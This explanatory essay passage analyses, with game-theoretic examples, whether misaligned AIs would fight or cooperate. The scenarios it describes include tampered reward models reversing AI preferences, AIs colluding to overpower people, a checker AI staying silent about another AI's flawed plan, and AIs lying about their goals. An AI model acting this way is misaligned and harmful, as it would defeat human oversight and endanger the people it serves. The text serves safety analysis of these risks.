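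Puri and Prakash point out that developers often download reward models from public collections and use them unchanged. If someone tampered with one, several developers could unknowingly train AIs on the same reversed preferences.

The experiments give fairly good evidence that narrow training can make models harmful well beyond the examples they learned from, but little evidence that it gives them a stable goal of making people worse off. Most of the experiments used brief extra training on models that were already well behaved, so their results may be a poor guide to a powerful AI whose goals developed over much longer training.

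### Who would side with whom

If an AI with a stable reversed goal appeared, it would oppose people and well-aligned AIs but agree with any other AI that had reversed the same concept. Suppose each AI's utilities have a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 with human welfare, and the parts unrelated to welfare are independent between AIs. The correlation between two AIs' utilities is then the product of their correlations with welfare. That gives 0.81 for two reversed AIs, the same as for two well-aligned ones, and −0.81 for a reversed AI and a well-aligned one.

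Two reversed AIs would therefore have little to fight over if their goals were impersonal, because each would be pleased to see the other make people miserable. A paperclip maker would not care whether people were happy or miserable, but it might object to both outcomes because living people take up matter that could be made into paperclips.

Two reversed AIs would be more likely to meet if the same fault had reversed both. If each of two developers had an independent 1% chance of reversing its AI by mistake, there would be about a 2% chance that exactly one AI was reversed and only a 0.01% chance that both were, so a reversed AI would usually face an opponent. But if both developers relied on the same faulty reward model, their AIs would tend to be reversed together.

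AIs that behave like ordinary villains wouldn't be such reliable allies, because they can have conflicting goals. As Evans puts it, "There's many ways to be misaligned, to be evil." He told Qureshi about a model that his team trained on 90 harmless facts about someone's tastes and life, which together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and spoke of expanding Germany's territory. A second model that had taken on another conqueror's character would seek the same land for a different country.

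### Spite

An AI might also want to harm others as an end in itself without reversing any general concept of welfare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines *spite* as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent might want to harm everyone, only those who have wronged it, or only members of a particular group.

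Whether two spiteful AIs would be allies depends on whom they want to hurt. Two that hated people could cooperate, but two that wanted to frustrate everyone would be enemies, since each would want the other to fail.

Spiteful AIs lose less by fighting each other. Suppose two AIs can split 100 units of resources equally or fight for them. Fighting destroys 40 units, and each AI has an even chance of taking the remaining 60. Let each AI value its own resources minus k times the other's, so that k measures its spite. Peace is then worth 50 − 50k to each AI and war is worth 30 − 30k on average, so each loses 20 × (1 − k) by fighting. That loss is 20 when k is 0 and 10 when k is 0.5. When k is 1, the two AIs want exactly opposite things and lose nothing by fighting. An AI with less to lose will take greater risks in bargaining, such as making a demand that the other side may refuse.

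The Center describes four ways in which training might favour spite:

- **As a threat.** If others believe that an agent will fight even at great cost to itself, they may give in to its demands. Training could then reward the spite that makes the threat believable.
- **As a way to win.** Developers might keep whichever agent scores highest in a group. With two agents, an action that costs the first 1 point and the second 3 improves the first agent's lead by 2.
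- **By imitation.** An AI that learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it may learn to value retaliation.
- **By accident.** A useful habit of punishing cheats might extend to cases where the punishment serves no purpose.

Selection for winning is weaker in large groups. With 100 agents, the action in the example helps the first agent against one rival but loses it a point relative to each of the other 98. Developers could also avoid the problem by rewarding each agent for its own score, regardless of how the others score.

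An AI's punishments could also be excessive because it never had to carry them out in training. Suppose agents in training all behave well because each threatens to punish any cheat forever. No agent ever carries out its threat, so training never corrects the punishment's severity. The first time another agent cheated or seemed to cheat, perhaps after the AI was in use, the AI might respond with extreme cruelty.

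According to the Center, few people want to harm everyone, but people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers. People in experiments take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again, and they care more about whether a punishment fits the offence than whether it will deter anyone. AIs that learn from human text or feedback would therefore be exposed to far more vengefulness than general malice.

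It isn't known whether any of these pressures would make a powerful AI lastingly spiteful. A spiteful habit from early training might survive into the AI's final goals, or later training might replace it. Developers might also make little use of the competitive environments that favour spite. The Center notes that we may want an AI to punish cheats even at some cost, and that this can be hard to distinguish from spite. Its more recent *Model Persona Research Agenda* studies how spite, sadism and similar traits arise in the characters that language models portray. If AIs do end up misaligned, the Center would rather they were indifferent to people than malicious.

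## Would AIs that want the same thing have anything to fight over?

Two AIs that share an impersonal goal, such as making as many people happy as possible, are partners. If one finds a better way to feed a city, the other gains just as much as if it had found the method itself. If each AI instead wants happy people under its own care, the two are rivals, because when one looks after a city, the other loses the chance to do so.

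AIs with the same impersonal goal can still disagree about methods. One might want to spend a budget on vaccines and the other on clean water. But both would want to find out which works better, and neither would mind losing the argument. AIs with competing goals would still be in conflict even if they agreed about every fact.

Rivalry doesn't have to lead to fighting, though, because fighting is usually expensive.

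### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AIs share a planet with 100 units of resources, and each AI values only the happy people under its own care. If they fight, the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80. On average, the stronger AI would get 48 units from fighting (0.6 × 80) and the weaker one 32 (0.4 × 80). The weaker AI would accept any share above 32, which leaves up to 68 for its rival. So both AIs would rather accept a split that gives the stronger one between 48 and 68 units than fight.

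*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) makes this argument about states. In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. More generally, if one side wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides a and b as fractions of the prize, both prefer any split that gives the first side between p − a and p + b. For the two AIs, p is 0.6 and the average costs are 0.12 and 0.08, which gives the same range of 48 to 68. Fearon concludes that a conflict of interests can't by itself explain a war between rational states. One also has to explain why they failed to find a deal both would have preferred.

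This calculation doesn't depend on what the AIs want the resources for. The numbers would be the same if the weaker AI made paperclips instead of looking after people. So two AIs with the same self-regarding goal are in the same position as two AIs with unrelated goals that need the same resources.

It does matter how much each AI values the other's use of its share. If a unit in an AI's own hands is worth 1 to it and a unit in the other's hands is worth s, where s is less than 1, both AIs prefer peace when the stronger AI's share lies between (48 − 68s)/(1 − s) and (68 − 48s)/(1 − s).

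| Value of a unit in the other AI's hands (s) | How the goals are related | Stronger AI's share in splits that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same impersonal goal | Any |
| 0.5 | Partly shared goal | 28 to 88 |
| 0 | Same self-regarding goal, or unrelated goals | 48 to 68 |
| −0.5 | Mild spite | 55 to 61 |
| −1 | Exactly opposite goals | None |

Two AIs can have no reason to fight even if their goals don't match perfectly. Once s reaches about 0.71, either AI would rather let the other have everything than fight over it. Two AIs with slightly different concepts of happiness might be above or far below that level, depending on how much each values the kind of future the other would create.

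### Different needs leave more room for trade

The AIs can gain even more from peace if they need different resources. Suppose the planet has 50 units of farmland and 50 of metal. An AI that looks after people values farmland at 1 per unit and metal at 0.1, and a paperclip maker values them the other way round. If each takes all of the resource it values more, each gets 50 out of a possible 55. If they fight as before and lose a fifth of everything, the stronger AI gets 26.4 on average and the weaker gets 17.6, so peace is worth 56 more to the two of them together.

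If both AIs look after people, they both want the farmland. The whole planet is worth 55 to either of them, so their shares add up to 55 however they divide it. Fighting would still give them 26.4 and 17.6 on average, or 44 together, so peace adds only 11. Rivals with the same goal have less to offer each other, because neither has anything that the other needs more.

This advantage of different goals may shrink as AIs become more powerful. An AI with good enough technology could turn most kinds of matter into whatever it needed, and more energy and computing power would help it pursue almost any goal.

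### Stakes that are hard to divide

AIs could divide farmland in almost any proportion, but control over the people alive today may be harder to share. Only one AI can have the final say over the laws everyone lives under. With enough resources, an AI could make more farmland or raise new generations, but it couldn't make a second set of the people alive today.

Two AIs that each wanted to be humanity's guardian would want the same position, so their shared concept would make them worse rivals than AIs with unrelated goals. A paperclip-making AI, for example, would not want to govern people for its own sake, and might leave that job to another AI in exchange for metal. Whether two guardians could divide the world between them depends on exactly what each wants. An AI that wants "all of humanity under my care" could not accept half the planet, but one that wants "many happy people under my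 care" could take its half and fill it with new people.

Fearon considers whether an indivisible prize could make war rational. One of his examples is the dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Suppose the two AIs each value sole control of humanity at 100 and anything less at nothing, and a war would reduce the value of winning to 80. No division can satisfy both. But they could still avoid a war in several ways:

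- **A lottery.** A draw that gives the stronger AI a 60% chance of control is worth 60 to it and 40 to the weaker AI, compared with 48 and 32 from fighting.
- **A side payment.** The stronger AI could take control and pay the weaker AI in other resources. Both would do better than by fighting if the payment was worth between 32 and 52.
- **Taking turns.** The stronger AI could govern for six years out of every ten.

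Lecture notes titled *The Causes of War* also list shared control. Fearon cites real cases of such remedies, including the United States' purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and the lotteries that Mafia bosses have apparently used to share out construction contracts. He therefore doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature. The two claimants to the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns on it, but this would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody thought of it. AIs might not care about such conventions, although the people they governed might object to a change of ruler every few years.

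However, all these remedies rely on the AIs keeping their promises. An AI that has just lost the lottery has nothing but could still expect 32 by fighting. An AI that governs first could use its six years to make sure its turn never ends.

An AI's attitude to risk can also make a divisible prize as hard to share as an indivisible one. Fearon assumes that neither side would rather gamble on everything than accept a fair share. But suppose each AI wants as many friendships as possible among the people it looks after. The number of possible friendships grows roughly with the square of the population, so 100 units are worth four times as much as 50. A 60% chance of having 80 units is then as good as having 62 for certain, and a 40% chance is as good as having 51. Those shares add up to 113, so no split of 100 units would satisfy both AIs, though a lottery for the whole planet still would. If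 returns diminished instead, with value growing as the square root of resources, both AIs would accept any split that gave the stronger one between 29 and 87 units.

### Why capable AIs might fight anyway

People have fought many wars despite the gains from peace, and very capable AIs might do so too. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue that *artificial general intelligences* (AGIs), which are AIs that can do a very wide range of tasks, might not avoid costly conflicts. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. The main causes are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and preferences that favour conflict.

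Private information can lead to war even when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose an AI is deciding how much of 100 units to offer a rival that may have a secret weapon. Without the weapon, the rival would win a war 40% of the time and would accept 32 units. With it, the rival would win 60% of the time and would accept no less than 48. The first AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the weapon exists. If it offers 48, it avoids war and keeps 52. If it offers 32, it has a 70% chance of keeping 68 and a 30% chance of a war worth 32 to it. The low offer is therefore worth about 57 on average, which makes it the better choice despite the 30% risk of war.

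Asking the rival about the weapon wouldn't help, because a rival without one would gain by claiming to have it. Fearon counts this incentive to mislead as one of only two convincing explanations for war between fully rational states. Missing information alone wouldn't explain a war, because the two sides could tell each other the truth if neither gained by lying.

AIs may be able to prove their claims in ways that states cannot. An AI could let its rival inspect a copy of its program, or run the copy in many simulated situations to see whether it keeps its word. But the rival would need to know that the copy was genuine. An AI that revealed a secret weapon might also give its rival a chance to prepare a defence.

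Fearon's other explanation is the inability to make binding promises, which matters most when the balance of power is changing. Suppose the stronger AI is about to open a data centre that will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. Once the data centre is running, the weaker AI could expect only 8 units from a war, and both would accept any split that gave it between 8 and 28. By fighting now, it can expect 32. The stronger AI would promise it 40 to avoid a war, but nothing would stop the stronger AI from breaking that promise after the data centre opened. If most of the value of the resources lies in the future, the weaker AI does best to attack at once. Developers already replace their models every few months, so shifts in power like this could be common among AIs.

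Binding promises can cause fights as well as prevent them. Before talks begin, each AI might bind itself to refuse any share below 60 units, hoping to gain an advantage. If both do this without knowing about the other's commitment, they will fight because their demands add up to 120 units, more than there is to share.

Clifton and colleagues also consider AIs that lose nothing by fighting, as when their goals are exact opposites. Better ways to prove claims or keep promises wouldn't help, because the AIs would have no agreement to reach.

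An AI that tries to do what its users want may not avoid all these problems either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), a companion piece, considers how such AIs might still fight wars that their users would not have approved. For example, an AI might commit itself to a bad way of bargaining before anyone understood the consequences.

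### AIs that can't prove they agree

Two AIs may share an impersonal goal and still distrust each other. If both want as many happy people as possible, no matter which AI looks after them, they have good reason to pool their resources. But an AI that wanted to make paperclips would also have a reason to say it wanted happy people, especially if that persuaded the other AI to disarm. The lie would be easy to tell, because an AI trained on human text would know how someone who cared about people would talk.

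Suppose an AI with a 60% chance of winning a fight considers handing all 100 units over to the other AI instead. All of them will serve the first AI's goal if the other AI shares it, and none will if it doesn't. Fighting would leave 80 units for that goal if both AIs share it, whoever wins, and an average of 48 if they don't. The first AI should therefore hand everything over only if it is at least 71% sure that they share the goal. Below that level, it would rather fight, even though the other AI may want the same thing.

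The first AI doesn't need complete trust to choose peace, however. If the AIs split the resources 60 to 40, it can use its 60 units for the goal whatever the other does, which is more than the 48 it could expect from fighting. AIs that share a goal but can't prove it are therefore more likely to settle into a cautious peace than to go to war. Each might keep its own territory and weapons, and they would use some resources to guard against a partner that was never a threat.

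Two copies of the same model should find it easier to prove that they are alike, since they could compare their parameters. But if each copy's goal is about itself, the comparison would only show that they want to take the same things from each other.

### Fighting to the end or merging

The most pessimistic prediction is that powerful AIs with unlimited goals would fight until only one was left, however similar they were. An AI that wants metal paperclips gains nothing from a universe full of plastic ones. Even an updated version of the same AI could be an enemy of the original if the update made it prefer red paperclips to blue ones.

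Supporters of this prediction think waiting would be dangerous for each AI. Suppose an AI's chance of overpowering people starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of equally matched AIs triples. If each is equally likely to win the final struggle, the AI's chance of ending up in control falls by a third every year. It would do best to attack people straight away, although it would almost certainly fail. If many AIs reasoned like this, the series of failed attacks would at least warn people of the danger.

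Alliances between such AIs might also be short-lived. Suppose each of two allies has a 50% chance of final control if both wait. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 51% and the other's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Whatever its ally does, an AI improves its chance by attacking, so both attack and end up with 20%. But this result depends on the one-point advantage of attacking an ally that waits. If attacking gave a 49% chance instead of 51%, each AI would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait too.

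The prediction also assumes that only one AI can have the universe. Two AIs that make paperclips could agree to make 70% of them from metal and 30% from plastic, and both might prefer this to a war that either could lose. *Value handshakes* describes such agreements between very powerful AIs, using an example from Scott Alexander. An AI built by people wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one built by aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war between them could destroy either one, would use up resources for making paperclips or thumbtacks, and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. The AIs might therefore agree to pursue a joint goal that gives some weight to both paperclips and thumbtacks.

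Yudkowsky also expects AGIs to reach agreements, according to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), which discusses whether they might merge their utility functions. One way to do so would be for the two AIs to build a successor together, give it all their resources, and have it maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

W = 0.6U + 0.4V

But a weighted sum doesn't necessarily produce a mixture. Suppose U is the number of metal paperclips and V the number of plastic ones, and a unit of resources makes the same number of either kind. Each unit then adds 0.6 to W if the successor uses it for metal and 0.4 if it uses it for plastic. The successor would make only metal paperclips, and the weaker AI would get nothing in return for its resources. To avoid this, the AIs could draw lots to choose the successor's goal, or write a 60:40 division of resources into that goal. The weighted sum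 works better with diminishing returns. If each AI's utility were the square root of the resources used for its goal, the successor would give 69 of every 100 units to the stronger AI's goal and 31 to the weaker AI's.

Merging may be hard for other reasons. An AI built from a neural network may have no separate utility function to copy into a successor. The AIs would also have to check that the successor had the goal they agreed on. And an AI that can do more damage in a war can demand more weight for its own goal, so the prospect of a merger might encourage the AIs to build weapons before they negotiate.

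The prediction that AIs would fight to the end depends on no promise between them holding, while the prediction that they would merge depends on powerful AIs finding a way to make promises hold. Each side tends to assume the condition it needs, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. But for most pairs of goals, whether promises would hold probably matters more than how similar the goals are, because makers of red and blue paperclips have as much to gain from a binding agreement as a paperclip maker and an AI that looks after people.

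### Would they cooperate against people?

If AIs can make deals with each other, they might also agree to act together against people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can readily prevent this, even with extremely intelligent AIs. He proposes giving different AIs different jobs, such as proposing a plan and looking for faults in it, limiting how the AIs communicate, and not relying on several copies of one model. He claims only that some arrangements would work, so examples of others that would fail don't refute him.

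Yudkowsky objects that if 20 AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do it. He doesn't think they would need similar goals, because they would have something to gain from a deal unless their goals were exact opposites or the case was similarly unusual. He thinks they would leave people out because people couldn't predict the AIs' behaviour well enough to take part.

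Critics of this view reply that AIs with randomly chosen long-term goals would all want control of the same universe, so whatever one gained, the others would lose. Any alliance between them would last only until one became strong enough to betray the others. On the critics' view, an AI would have no more reason to side with another AI than with people.

The disagreement depends partly on which outcomes are possible. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals, and each values controlling the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

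| Outcome | Value to the first AI | Value to the second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people can still shut both AIs down, each AI would prefer to overpower people and then toss a coin for the universe, because a half chance is better than none. So the AIs share an interest in defeating people, even if they become enemies afterwards. If people no longer have that power, only the first two rows remain, and the critics are right that the conflict is complete. But by then people would have lost most of their influence over what happens.

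If two AIs had exactly opposite goals, they would have no common interest in defeating people, and the one less likely to win control afterwards might even help people shut both down. But it would be dangerous to seek such help by training one AI to want the opposite of what another wants, especially if one of them was meant to value human welfare.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore seems right about motives. Goals as different as paperclips and happy people would not by themselves stop AIs from cooperating against people. But even AIs that wanted to cooperate would have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. Drexler's proposals are meant to make those steps difficult.

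Using one AI to check another could work less well if they share a goal than if their goals are unrelated. Suppose developers reward an AI with computing time for every fault it finds in another AI's plans. If each AI wanted computing time for itself, the checker would have a reason to report the other's plan to get more. But if both wanted the same slightly wrong version of human happiness, no matter who brought it about, the checker would gain more from letting the plan succeed than from any reward. The two wouldn't need to communicate, because the checker could recognise a plan that suited its goal and choose not to report it.

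### What agreement and rivalry would mean for people

*The Polarity Problem* argues that worlds with several AGIs tend to be safer for people than worlds with only one. How much safer would depend on whether the AIs were rivals. If several AIs shared an impersonal goal, they would act much like a single AI. That would work out well if the goal happened to be good for people, but if it wasn't, none of the AIs would have a reason to object.

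If the AIs had self-regarding or unrelated goals, people might be able to side with one against another. Suppose one AI has 40% of the power, a second AI has 30% and people have the other 30%, and any two together can defeat the third. The two AIs might join forces, but either might do better by allying with people, for example if people offered it more resources or were easier to trust than the other AI. An AI that feared its rival might also warn people about the rival's plans.

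But people would have little to offer once they were much weaker than the AIs. Any agreement to share the planet would then reflect what the AIs could gain or lose by fighting each other. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could reach a fair and lasting peace that left no room for people. People might also be difficult partners. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises the possibility that AIs would expect contracts to be followed much more strictly than people do, and might refuse to deal with someone who had missed a deadline by five seconds.

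Rival AIs that wanted people under their own care would at least have a reason to keep people alive. If people were free to move between the AIs' territories, the AIs might compete by offering them better lives, much as cities compete for residents. Otherwise, an AI might guard its population like property and threaten its rival's population to get better terms. If a war killed a fifth of the people the AIs were fighting over, about 1.6 billion would die at today's population.
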